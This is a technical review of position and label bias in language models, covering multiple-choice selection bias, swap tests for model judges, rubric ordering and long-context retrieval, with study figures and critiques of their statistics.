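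Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, worked out exactly how the two kinds of measure are related. They rotate the options of a question so that each content visits each of the *K* slots once. If the model sticks to one content throughout, its picks land once on every letter and add nothing to any imbalance. Only questions on which the answer changes can make the totals uneven. Let φ be the share of such questions, *f* a letter's share of all picks, and *g* its share of the picks on the changing questions. Then

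*f* − 1/*K* = φ (*g* − 1/*K*)

and, taking standard deviations across the letters,

SD(*f*) = φ × SD(*g*)

The imbalance is the share of answers that change multiplied by how strongly those answers lean towards particular slots. If 10% of one model's answers change and their lean has a standard deviation of 0.20, the product is 0.02. If 40% of another model's answers change and their lean has a standard deviation of 0.05, the product is also 0.02, although the second model is far less reliable. RStd calculated over rotations splits in a similar way. GPT-3.5-turbo's fall in RStd from 5.5 to 1.0 could mean that fewer answers depended on the order, or that just as many did but favoured particular slots less strongly.

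Ok and colleagues measured both factors for 41 open models on 12 tests. The share of answers that changed fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Within a test, changes were concentrated on questions where the model's two leading options had similar probabilities. The link with accuracy fits what Wei and colleagues saw across tasks. When the order of the options was reversed, PaLM 2 changed 9.0% of its answers on OpenBookQA, where it was right 85% of the time, and 67.6% on MathQA, where it was right 30% of the time.

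Each model's lean followed its general preference among the letters, which Ok and colleagues estimated from 5% of the questions by rotating the answer options. They describe this as a bias towards symbols. But rotation moves the answer texts while the letters stay in place, so the estimate also includes any preference for positions.

The designs used so far can be compared as follows.

| Design | What it isolates | Main weakness |
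|---|---|---|
| Right answer moved to each slot | Letter and place combined | Cannot separate them |
| Letters shuffled | The lean towards letters | Unnatural lists |
| Labels deleted | The lean towards places | Changes how the model gives its answer |
| Rare symbols shuffled | The lean towards symbols | Models handle the symbols badly |
| Labels or order reversed | Answers changed by each | Only two orders, unnatural lists |
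| Options rotated | How often answers change, and where they lean | Cannot separate letter from place |

Even an answer that never changes when the options are reordered may have little to do with the question. In a test reported in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), three models saw the options for 400 legal questions but not the questions. Moving the right answer to each position in turn changed the average score by at most 2.2 points from the score in the printed order. Some right answers are recognisable from their wording alone, and reordering the options cannot reveal this.

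### Where the preferences come from

Zheng and colleagues found no shared pattern of preferences for option letters within the Llama and Llama 2 families. They looked for one to test whether the bias comes from training data. If "C" is the right answer more often than "A" in the exam questions a model has read, the model may learn to favour it, and models trained on the same data should then have similar preferences. Alzahrani and colleagues also found differences between Llama 2 models when they moved the right answer from slot to slot. Llama-2-7B did best with the answer at A (66.4%), its chat version at B (69.4%) and Llama-2-13B at C (68.7%).

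The training data could still be a cause, since models of different sizes could learn different preferences from the same text. Zheng and colleagues guess that the preferences arise from a combination of the data, its order, the model's size and the training settings. They did not train models to test this, and their experiments cannot show which of these factors matter most.

*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models also place the right answer unevenly when they write multiple-choice questions. Machine-written questions are therefore one possible source of biased training data.

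Fine-tuning for other purposes, such as chat, can evidently increase selection bias as well as reduce it. On MMLU, the chat version of Llama-2-70B has an RStd of 12.8, against 4.1 for the base model. For Llama-2-7B, the chat version has the lower score, 13.5 against 23.0. The direction can also change with the test, since on CommonsenseQA Llama-2-70B's chat version scores 3.1 and the base model 7.3.

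Preferences are more regular within a single model. Llama-30B leaned towards A and B on several tests and GPT-3.5-turbo towards C and B, though the ranking of the letters varied by subject. PriDe, the correction proposed by Zheng and colleagues, relies on this partial similarity. It estimates a model's letter preferences on a few questions and corrects for them on the rest.

Worked examples in the prompt can shift a model's preferences among the answer options. With five examples, the average RStd of the 20 models on MMLU fell from 12.4 to 9.4. But Llama-30B, which had avoided C without examples, began to favour it, and the RStd of Vicuna-v1.3-7B rose from 5.3 to 7.5.

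Alzahrani and colleagues tried examples whose answers all had the same letter, and reported that accuracy fell by 12 to 28 points. That figure is far too high because they compared scores on three difficult subjects with a baseline for all 57. On the same three subjects, the four models had scored 33% to 41% with ordinary examples. Compared with those scores, examples that were all answered "A" lowered accuracy by 4 to 11 points. Examples that were all answered with any other letter changed it by −4.3 to +2.0 points, much of which could be chance.

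### Newer models, other prompts and other languages

The models in these early experiments are now several generations old. Li and colleagues ran the broadest recent test, on eight models from Qwen3-1.7B to DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and GPT-5.2. They moved the right answer through all four slots on MMLU and used four styles of prompt. The model either answers at once or reasons step by step first, in each case with or without five worked examples. The table gives the gap in percentage points between the best and worst slot in English. The number in each Qwen3 name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

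| Model | Direct, no examples | Direct, five examples | Step by step, no examples | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
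| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The smallest model is the most biased, but size predicts bias poorly among the rest, although Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less bias. When the models answer immediately without examples, Qwen3-235B has nearly twice the gap of Qwen3-8B. Larger Qwen models consistently have smaller gaps only when they reason step by step without examples, and the gaps are small in that setting anyway.

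Some of the benefit of size is really a benefit of accuracy. Ok and colleagues point out that over a full rotation, each question with a changing answer must produce at least one wrong answer. If *A* is the average accuracy, it follows that

φ ≤ *K* (1 − *A*)

The difference in accuracy between any two slots can't exceed φ, the share of questions on which the model's answer changes when the correct option moves to a different slot. If each question is asked with the correct option in each of four slots, a model with an average accuracy of 95% can change its answer on at most 20% of questions, and a model with 99% accuracy on at most 4%.

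Step-by-step reasoning helped more than model size did. Without examples, it lowered the average gap across the eight models from 8.0 to 3.5 points, though it made no difference for GPT-5.2 and made DeepSeek-V3.2 slightly worse. Zheng and colleagues had found that it barely changed RStd on GPT-3.5-turbo, so the newer models seem to benefit more from it.

The effect of reasoning on position bias may also depend on whether the question has a right answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested four models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on choices that reveal attitudes to risk, where no option is correct. Asking for reasoning first raised the estimated position bias of three of them, from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1. The bias of Qwen 3 changed direction, from 0.31 to −1.14. Reasoning also tended to make the choices more deterministic, which may explain some of the increase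 but not the reversal.

Worked examples are the riskiest part of a prompt in Li and colleagues' table. With five examples and no reasoning, the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B dropped by 56.9 points when the right answer moved from A to B. The larger Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.2 also did much worse with examples than without. Li and colleagues took the examples from an existing collection and suspect that an uneven spread of answer letters in such examples can add bias. GPT-5.2 did well with examples that had no reasoning, but had its largest English gap, 8.1 points, when the examples included reasoning. Testing with a single prompt style can evidently make a model look better or worse than it is.

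Good results in English don't always carry over to other languages. Li and colleagues repeated the step-by-step test without examples in Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, using 1,425 questions per language. Qwen3-32B's gap was 2.9 points in English but 29.5 in Arabic, and Qwen3-30B's was 3.4 in English but 27.5 in Japanese. GPT-5.2 had gaps of 4.1 to 6.0 points in three of the languages but 20.8 in Chinese, so on at least a fifth of the Chinese questions, whether it answered correctly depended on the position of the right answer. Li and colleagues don't explain why its gap was so much larger in Chinese. Only DeepSeek-V4 had a small gap in every language, at most 3.4 points.

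These tests measure selection bias as a whole, so they can't show whether GPT-5.2's trouble in Chinese is with a particular option letter or a particular position.

### Are reasoning models immune?

Reasoning models, which Li and colleagues call thinking models, are trained to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Li and colleagues describe them as "nearly immune" to position bias. The evidence is thin, because they tested two models with thinking switched on, both from DeepSeek, and show the results as curves without reporting the gaps.

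With thinking on, DeepSeek-V3.2 became more even across the answer slots. It had room to improve, since its gap in Japanese was 12.4 points without thinking. DeepSeek-V4 was already almost even without thinking, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, so there was little room for improvement, and its score fell with thinking on. The claim of near-immunity on multiple-choice questions therefore rests mostly on DeepSeek-V3.2.

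Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on 1,037 five-option questions from the American law school admission test. He found that shuffling the options had no meaningful effect on performance.

This support is weaker than it sounds. Ku compared accuracy in the printed order and in one random order. If the correct answers are spread across all positions in both orders, a model's gains in the positions it favours and its losses in the others largely cancel out, as they did in Llama-30B's ordinary score. Ku also checked whether the models picked each letter equally often, which is a better test of consistent bias.

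The six larger models also had little room to show a bias, because they scored between 93.2% and 98.8%. If GPT-5 scored 98.8% on each of the five rotations of the options, at most 6% of its answers could change. A fairer test would put the right answer in each position on questions that these models often get wrong.

Position bias does appear when the choices are harder. *Tampered ML* (October 2026) had recent reasoning models compare a machine learning research design with a version containing a planted flaw. It reports that models often chose the sound design in one order but not in the other, and that the errors usually favoured the same position. Claude Opus 4.6 showed one of the most visible effects, even though its explanations identified the flaw 92% of the time in the order where it chose correctly. Several models also reasoned for longer and were less confident when the sound design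 came second.

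## Audits of models that judge and choose

To check for position bias in a model that compares two essays or two chatbot replies, researchers use the swap test. They reverse the order of the two responses and see whether the model still prefers the same one. These comparisons usually have no answer key, so researchers can't move the correct answer from slot to slot.

### The swap test in practice

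A pairwise judging prompt contains a question, two responses under headings such as "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", and an instruction to name the better one or, in many versions, declare a tie. The researcher sends the prompt twice, swapping the responses the second time but leaving the headings in place. If the judge picks A and then B, it has chosen the same response both times, but if it picks A both times, it has chosen by slot. Since each heading stays with its slot, the test measures position bias and token bias together.

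In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT and GPT-4 score the answers of Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot, against ChatGPT's own on 80 questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. The prompt told both judges not to let the order affect their judgment. ChatGPT still favored the second answer, and with it as the judge, Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answers came first and 82.5% when they came second. The two verdicts conflicted on 66 questions. GPT-4 favored the first answer, and with it as the judge, Vicuna won 51.3% of the comparisons when its answers came first and 23.8% when they came second, with conflicts on 37 questions.

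*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* used a harder test. GPT-3.5 answered each question twice, so the judges had to compare two very similar responses. The paper also repeated the test with the assistants renamed, to check whether the judges favoured a position or a name.

| Judge | Names | Consistent | Favoured the first | Favoured the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | usual | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
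| Claude-v1 | changed | 56.2% | 11.2% | 28.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | usual | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | changed | 51.2% | 38.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4 | usual | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4 | changed | 66.2% | 28.7% | 5.0% |

Claude-v1's bias reversed when the assistants' names changed, which means much of it was token bias towards "Assistant A". GPT-4's bias hardly changed, which suggests that it was due to position.

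GPT-3.5 favoured the first response here, but ChatGPT, which ran on a version of the same model, strongly favoured the second in Wang and colleagues' test. The difference may come from the prompts, since one required a verdict and the other a pair of numerical scores. A finding that a model "prefers the first response" may hold only for one prompt and one kind of material.

### Why close pairs flip more

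Wang and colleagues also compared Vicuna with Alpaca-13B, a weaker chatbot. GPT-4 gave conflicting verdicts on only 4 of the 80 questions. Across all the comparisons, its verdicts often conflicted when its scores for the two responses differed by at most one point, and rarely when they differed by three or more.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, reached the same conclusion on a much larger scale, with 15 judges and more than 150,000 judgments. The quality gap between responses strongly affected consistency, while their length had little effect. The position a judge favored also changed from task to task.

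Their measure of the quality gap is partly circular, though, because they calculated it from the judges' own verdicts. They counted each flipped pair as half a win for each side and defined the gap as the distance between a model's win rate and one half. If a share *x* of the pairs flips, the gap can't exceed (1 − *x*)/2. With flips on 60% of pairs, the measured gap is at most 0.2, however much the responses differ in quality. Some of the link between small gaps and frequent flips therefore follows from how the gap is defined. Wang and colleagues' score gaps have a similar weakness, since they come from the judge under test.

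Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, avoided this problem by setting the quality gap between answers in advance. Their test suite, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each, and a judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders. In the easy version, the six answers come from models ranging from Gemini-2.5-Pro to the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B. In the hard version, all six come from Gemini-2.5-Flash. Scores from a separate model confirmed that the hard answers were closer in quality.

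The 13 judges gave contradictory verdicts on an average of 14.7% of the easy pairs and 41.3% of the hard ones. The rate rose from 7.2% on easy pairs to 25.0% on hard ones for Gemini-2.5-Pro, the most consistent judge, from 14.3% to 43.6% for GPT-5-Chat, and from 22.1% to 57.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. This is much better evidence that close pairs cause flips, because closeness was determined without using the judges.

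In a preliminary check on 1,120 pairs, Feng and colleagues found inconsistency rates of 76.2% for Llama3-8B, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. They present these rates as position bias, but the rates are best read as upper limits on it, because a single swap can't separate the effect of order from chance, and their rule also counts a win in one order and a tie in the other as an inconsistency.

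Graduate students also judged the pairs, and disagreed on 14.5% of the easy ones and 33.2% of the hard ones. Ten of the 13 models had a higher rate on the hard pairs. But the two orders of each pair went to different students, so the students' rates mostly reflect disagreement between people. They show that the hard pairs really are hard, but not how much order affects a human judge.

How close two responses seem in quality also depends on the judge. Norman and colleagues ran swap tests on MT-Bench, where the labels record human preferences, and on JudgeBench, where one response is objectively better. The median flip rate of 16 judges rose from about 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 12.7% to 38.0%.

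By contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped about two fifths less often on JudgeBench. Excluding ties, both agreed with its answer key more than 95% of the time. A subtle mistake in a mathematical solution makes the comparison close only if the judge can't find the mistake.

### The same judge, different leans

A newer judge can be more biased than an older one. Norman and colleagues measured judges' directional lean on MT-Bench with a score on which 0 means no lean and 0.5 is the maximum. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, scored 0.083, while GPT-4o, from two years earlier, scored 0.045. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.002 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004, but the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125.

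The researchers had predicted that three models built for reasoning would all score below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038. This was hardly a fair test of reasoning, because they had switched reasoning off to keep the judges comparable.

*BayesJudge* estimates each judge's position bias as a parameter β. Its statistical model separates the effects of content and position in log-odds, as in the earlier examples. Leaving ties aside, when two responses are equally good, the odds that the judge picks the favoured slot are e^(2|β|) to 1.

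The researchers applied this to pairs of news summaries, with the judges at a temperature of 0. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a β of about −2.35, so its odds of choosing the second of two equally good summaries were roughly 110 to 1. GPT-4o-mini's β of −0.57 gives odds of about 3 to 1. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's β of −0.11 gives odds of about 5 to 4, and the margin of uncertainty includes zero, which would mean no position bias.

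These results don't carry over to other material. On MT-Bench, Haiku 4.5 had a directional score of only 0.041, which was ordinary among the 21 judges. GPT-4o-mini's bias changed direction. On the summaries, it stuck to the second slot in 273 pairs and to the first in 27, but in Yagubyan's experiment the first response won most of the runs on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini, the other judge in that experiment, favoured the first response on 17 of 29, which is well within the range expected by chance.

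The studies used different prompts and different texts, so it isn't clear which matters more. Either way, anyone who relies on a judge has to run the swap test on their own prompt and texts.

### Scoring one response at a time

Asking the judge to score one response at a time removes the effect of response order, but the scores can differ from the same judge's pairwise verdicts. On SAGE's hard pairs, GPT-5-Chat's scores agreed with its pairwise verdicts only 41.5% of the time, the highest rate among the 13 judges.

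A judge that scores answers often works from a rubric, a list that describes what each score means. Choosing a score from this list is also a multiple-choice question, so the order of the options may affect the choice. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six open models for this bias. They listed the five scores in ten orders, chosen so that each score appeared twice in each place. Over the ten runs, a judge that ignored order would pick each place 20% of the time, whatever scores it gave.

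On the summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last place 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B picked the first place more often, 27.8% of the time, and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B picked each place close to 20% of the time. Each number moved with its description, so a preference for a particular number would cancel out over the ten orders. These differences therefore reflect position bias without token bias, which ordinary swap tests can't isolate.

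The order of the criteria also matters when a judge scores a text on several, such as coherence, fluency and relevance, in a single reply. Xu and colleagues rotated the criteria and found that a criterion's place in the list affected its score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The largest shift was 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

In everyday use a rubric nearly always runs from 1 to 5, so a judge that favours the last option gives higher scores. If it raised every response's score equally, the ranking of the responses would not change. To check whether the ranking changes, Xu and colleagues ranked four responses to each prompt twice, once by their average score over the ten orders and once by their score in the usual order. The top response differed on 15% to 41% of the prompts, depending on the judge and dataset.

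That range probably overstates the effect of position bias. Scores from one fixed order are nearly always whole numbers, so responses will often tie for first place, and averaging over ten orders breaks those ties. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no position bias, yet its top response still changed on 21% to 38% of the prompts. Xu and colleagues attribute this to variation on individual items. The result does show that the top responses differ little under a coarse scale.

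### The judge that preferred "(B)"

Label bias can also affect judges that sort texts into categories. In *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) asked Llama 2 7B whether 10,000 snippets from film reviews, half of them positive and half negative, were "(A) Negative" or "(B) Positive". The model answered "(B)" almost every time, so it got 100% of the positive snippets right but only 15% of the negative ones.

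Two familiar human habits could explain this. People tend to prefer positive answers, and they tend to prefer whatever they saw last. Papadatos and Freedman separated these explanations with two changes to the prompt:

| Options as printed | What a liking for positive answers predicts | What a liking for the last option predicts | What the model favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Negative, (B) Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive |
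| (A) Positive, (B) Negative | Positive | Negative | Negative |
| (B) Positive, (A) Negative | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| (B) Negative, (A) Positive | Positive | Positive | Negative |

The second row rules out a preference for positive answers, and the last two rule out a preference for the last option (recency bias). Only a preference for the letter "B" fits all four rows. An ordinary swap test would have stopped after the second row, and the result would have been mistaken for recency bias.

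To fix this, they replaced the letters with "(P)" for positive and "(N)" for negative. The model then classified 75% of the positive snippets and 96% of the negative ones correctly, which raised its overall accuracy from about 58% to 86%. They concluded that the bias seemed to be gone. However, the model still leaned towards "negative", and they did not test whether this came from the letter "N", the second place in the list or the reviews themselves.

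### Preferences that depend on the order

Some choices have no right answer. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to choose the stronger of two job candidates or the better paint colour for a child's room. They sorted the CVs and colours into four levels of quality and compared only options from the same level. They also picked pairs in which the model did not consistently prefer either option.

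In both domains, the models favoured the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor, but the quality level at which they switched varied. For colours, GPT-4o-mini switched after the top two levels, Claude 3 Haiku after the top one and Llama 3 8B after the top three. With three options, the favoured position again moved later in most cases as quality fell, though it was sometimes the middle. At a temperature of 0, GPT-4o-mini always chose the colour in the middle position at the third quality level.

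Yin and colleagues suggest that a model compares each option with an implicit standard, and that being first helps an option that beats the standard and hurts one that doesn't. They have no direct evidence for this, and it doesn't explain the preference for the middle. The shift was also measured on few items, since each model saw only one pair of colours per level. It might explain why GPT-4o-mini favours different positions in different audits, but nobody has tested that.

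The names on the CVs also influenced the choices. Yin and colleagues assigned the CVs to invented people with common American names, chosen to avoid ethnic and social associations. Claude 3 Haiku still favoured some names. It picked "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 direct comparisons, although each name appeared equally often with each CV. They also ran comparisons in which they swapped only the names, to check that the accompanying address or email was not responsible.

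The order of the candidates usually affected the choice more than their identity did. When a man and a woman competed, GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in its favoured slot 92.8% of the time, compared with 93.6% when both candidates were the same gender. It chose women 54.8% of the time overall. An audit of hiring bias that shows each pair in only one order could therefore mistake an order effect for a gender effect.

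### Robust, fragile and indifferent

A model that always picks the first of two colours may have no preference between them, or it may have a preference that is weaker than its position bias. Yin and colleagues distinguish these cases by presenting the colours in both orders, at temperatures of 0 and 1. Only at 1 does the model sample from all its possible answers, so a weak preference can show up in how often it picks each colour.

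| Preference | Choices at temperature 0 | Choices at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | The same option in both orders | That option more than half the time |
| Fragile | The same slot in both orders | One option more than half the time |
| Indifferent | The same slot in both orders | Each option half the time |

They illustrate a fragile preference with invented numbers. Suppose colour *a* is worth 5 to the model, colour *b* is worth 5.1, and coming first adds 0.2. Without randomness, the first colour always wins (5.2 against 5.1 when *a* is first, 5.3 against 5 when *b* is first), which hides the preference for *b*. Now add a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option's value. *b* then wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second. Its average over both orders is 62.5%, which reveals the preference.

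At a temperature of 0, the real models chose the same slot at least 98% of the time for each of the 12 colour pairs, one pair for each combination of model and quality level. At a temperature of 1, they showed a statistically significant preference for one colour in eight of the 12 pairs. For one pair of CVs, the model chose one 1.5 times as often as the other. Yin and colleagues conclude that the order of the options can lead a model to choose one that is worse by the model's own standard.

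The boundary between "fragile" and "indifferent" depends on how many answers the researcher collects. Let *v* again be the preference based on content, in log-odds, and let *s* be the combined push from label and position. At a temperature of 1, the share of choices that go to the preferred option over both orders is

½ [σ(*v* + *s*) + σ(*v* − *s*)]

where σ turns log-odds into a probability. The share is above one half whenever *v* is positive, so with enough answers almost any "indifferent" pair would turn out to be fragile. A strong push also hides the preference at a temperature of 1. If *v* is 0.5, the share is 62% without any push but only 50.9% with a push of 4. The 100 answers that Yin and colleagues collected for each colour pair would not reveal so small a difference.

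When a model is forced to choose once between two options, its choice may reflect an option's position, its label or a name rather than a preference. Getting a steady answer over many repetitions of the same prompt does not establish a preference, because position bias can also produce a steady answer. Testing for a preference requires, at a minimum, presenting the options in both orders, sampling many times and letting the model express indifference. Even then, the results only measure how often the model chooses each option, and a model that chooses one 55% of the time does not strongly prefer it.

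BayesJudge gives a proof that supports the last requirement. Suppose a model that must choose picks X 60% of the time and Y 40%. It may prefer X in 60% of cases and Y in 40%. Alternatively, it may have no preference in 50% of cases, prefer X in 30% and Y in 20%, and split the undecided cases 60/40 between X and Y. Both possibilities produce the same forced choices, so no amount of such data can show how often the model was undecided.

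### Is a flip an error or a tie?

There is a reasonable defence of judges that flip when the order of the responses is swapped. If two responses are equally good, a judge that has to choose does no more harm by always taking the first than by tossing a coin. The MT-Bench paper uses a scoring rule that reflects this view. A model wins a comparison only if the judge prefers its response in both orders, and a contradiction counts as a tie. The paper also acknowledges that even people sometimes couldn't distinguish the paired answers in its swap test. Flips are concentrated among close pairs, which fits this defence well.

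Not every flip can be counted as a tie. In each JudgeBench pair, one response is objectively better, so at least one of GPT-4o-mini's two verdicts was wrong on each of the 38.0% of pairs where it flipped. Calling these flips ties would hide the judge's failure to identify the better response. The same applies to ChatGPT's comparison of Vicuna with Alpaca, where its verdict changed with the order on 42 of the 80 questions, although GPT-4 judged Vicuna the winner 92.5% of the time in either order.

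Many judges could also have declared a tie, but picked a winner both times, X in one order and Y in the other. The MT-Bench prompt allowed ties, and the judges used them correctly when the two answers were identical. Yin and colleagues' results give another reason to doubt that a flip means the judge has no preference, because most of the order-dependent colour choices in their study concealed one. Their pairs were unusually close by design, so the results show that hidden preferences exist, but not how common they are among ordinary flips.

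Counting contradictory verdicts as ties is still a sensible way to avoid declaring false winners. But it also hides real differences, and it hides more of them the more sensitive the judge is to order.

### Leaderboards and training data

Suppose a judge compares models X and Y on 100 questions. It prefers X in both orders on 40 of them and Y in both orders on 20, and takes the first response on the remaining 40. X's score then depends on how the researcher handles the order:

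| Procedure | X's win rate |
|---|---|
| X always first | 80% |
| X always second | 40% |
| Random order, one verdict per question | 60% on average |
| Both orders, contradictions count as half a win each | 60% |
| Both orders, contradictions dropped | 67% |

Showing the answers in a fixed order can change the winner. Randomizing the order removes the advantage of position but leaves 40 of the verdicts to chance, so the result varies from run to run. Asking in both orders gives the same average without that variation, but takes twice as many queries.

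Noise of this kind can change a ranking. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) describes an earlier analysis of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built on people's votes, in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones could move two models by up to five ranks. A judge that chooses by position also produces random votes when the responses are shown in random order. Models close together on a leaderboard are also likely to give responses of similar quality, and judges flip most often on such responses.

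Feng and colleagues designed SAGE's hard version to imitate training, where the candidates usually come from a single model. If GPT-5-Chat labelled each of those pairs in only one order, up to 43.6% of the labels would depend on which response came first. These errors would mostly weaken the training signal if the order were random, but would bias it in one direction if the order were systematic. For example, if a developer always listed the newer model's response second, a judge that favoured the second position would reward the newer model.

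When a model scores a single response with a rubric, the researcher can shuffle the score options instead of swapping responses. Xu and colleagues found that a few random orders are enough to reduce the error for most models. They warn that changing the winner on so many prompts would also change what a model learns when the scores serve as rewards, or which response a system shows when it generates several and keeps the best. They did not train a model on the scores, so the size of that effect is still unknown.

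## Long documents: measurements, theory and training

Position bias also appears when a model has to find a fact in a long prompt. Part of this bias follows from how language models process text, and several groups have tried to remove it through training.

### The "lost in the middle" experiment

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Only one passage was known to contain the answer. The others were decoys, chosen because a search system ranked them as the most relevant passages without the answer. Twenty passages came to about 3,000 tokens. The researchers varied the position of the passage with the answer and counted a response as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in it.

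The table shows the percentage of correct responses by the answer's position among 20 passages. The last column gives the score without any passages.

| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 |
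| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell 22 points when the answer moved from the first passage to the tenth, leaving it lower than with no passages at all. Its accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, high when the answer was near the start or end and low when it was in the middle. The effect was much weaker in other models. Accuracy varied by less than five points for Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct, while LongChat-13B did well when the answer was at the start but hardly recovered when it was at the end.

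One possible cause is that the question came after the passages. These models process text from left to right, so a question at the end can't affect how they process the passages before it. Liu and colleagues tested this by putting the question both before and after the material. This raised the worst score of one GPT-3.5 model from 45.6% to 100% on an artificial task of finding a random string in a list of 300 pairs. It hardly changed the curve on the Wikipedia passages, so the position of the question can't be the main cause there.

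### The same test on current models

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 documents, placing the answer at the same five positions (0, 4, 9, 14 and 19). They used 500 questions in each of four languages. The table gives the gap in percentage points between the best and worst positions.

| Model | Average | Arabic | Chinese | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.0 | 6.7 | 8.5 | 6.8 | 9.8 |
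| Qwen3-8B | 4.1 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.9 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.3 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.2 | 5.5 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the gap shrinks as models grow, but most of the drop comes between the two smallest models. The average hardly changes from Qwen3-8B to DeepSeek-V4, which is 200 times larger.

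The smallest gaps may be due to chance. Suppose a model has no favourite place, but one in ten of its answers changes between right and wrong whenever the document moves. With 500 questions and five places, the gap would average about 2.3 points. GPT-5.2's gap of 2.2 points is what we would expect from a slightly unstable model with no bias towards any place.

The new test is easier, so these figures don't measure the progress made since GPT-3.5. Li and colleagues drew the 19 decoys at random from the same dataset. When Liu and colleagues tried random decoys, every model scored higher, and they point out that a model can then often recognise the right passage by the words it shares with the question. Even so, most of the current models still show a shallow U-shaped curve.

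Long reasoning before the answer made the two DeepSeek models perform more evenly across positions. To find out why, Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without. In 38% of them, the model without reasoning failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in another 28% it cited documents but missed the most relevant one. Because they examined only questions where reasoning helped, the analysis can't show how often reasoning makes an answer worse.

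### Much longer prompts

Twenty short passages fill a tiny part of a current model's context window. A flat curve over a few thousand tokens is not evidence about a book-length prompt, because the shape of the curve can change with length. *HELMET* (2024), a collection of long-context tests, placed facts at six depths in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with facts near the end of the prompt, and in long prompts they often did better with facts in the middle than with facts at the beginning.

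*Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) measured how accurately four commercial models used facts placed at many depths in a prompt, averaging over prompt lengths. The results differed sharply between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 found literal facts almost perfectly at every depth, while ChatGPT-5-mini's accuracy fell to about 80% for facts exactly halfway through. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the deepest U-shaped curve, and its accuracy on questions that required an inference dropped to nearly 50% in the middle. An instruction not to make things up also caused ChatGPT-5-mini to fail systematically on facts in the middle and later parts of prompts that filled more than 60% of its capacity.

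A model's behaviour also depends on whether the prompt is longer than the texts it trained on. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) shows this in tiny models trained on inputs of 96 tokens. At that length, they did best on answers near the beginning. At 768 tokens the pattern reversed, and the standard model's accuracy rose from about 21% for answers in the first tenth of the input to about 42% in the last tenth. Picking a value from the input at random would score 25%, so the model was no longer retrieving answers from the beginning.

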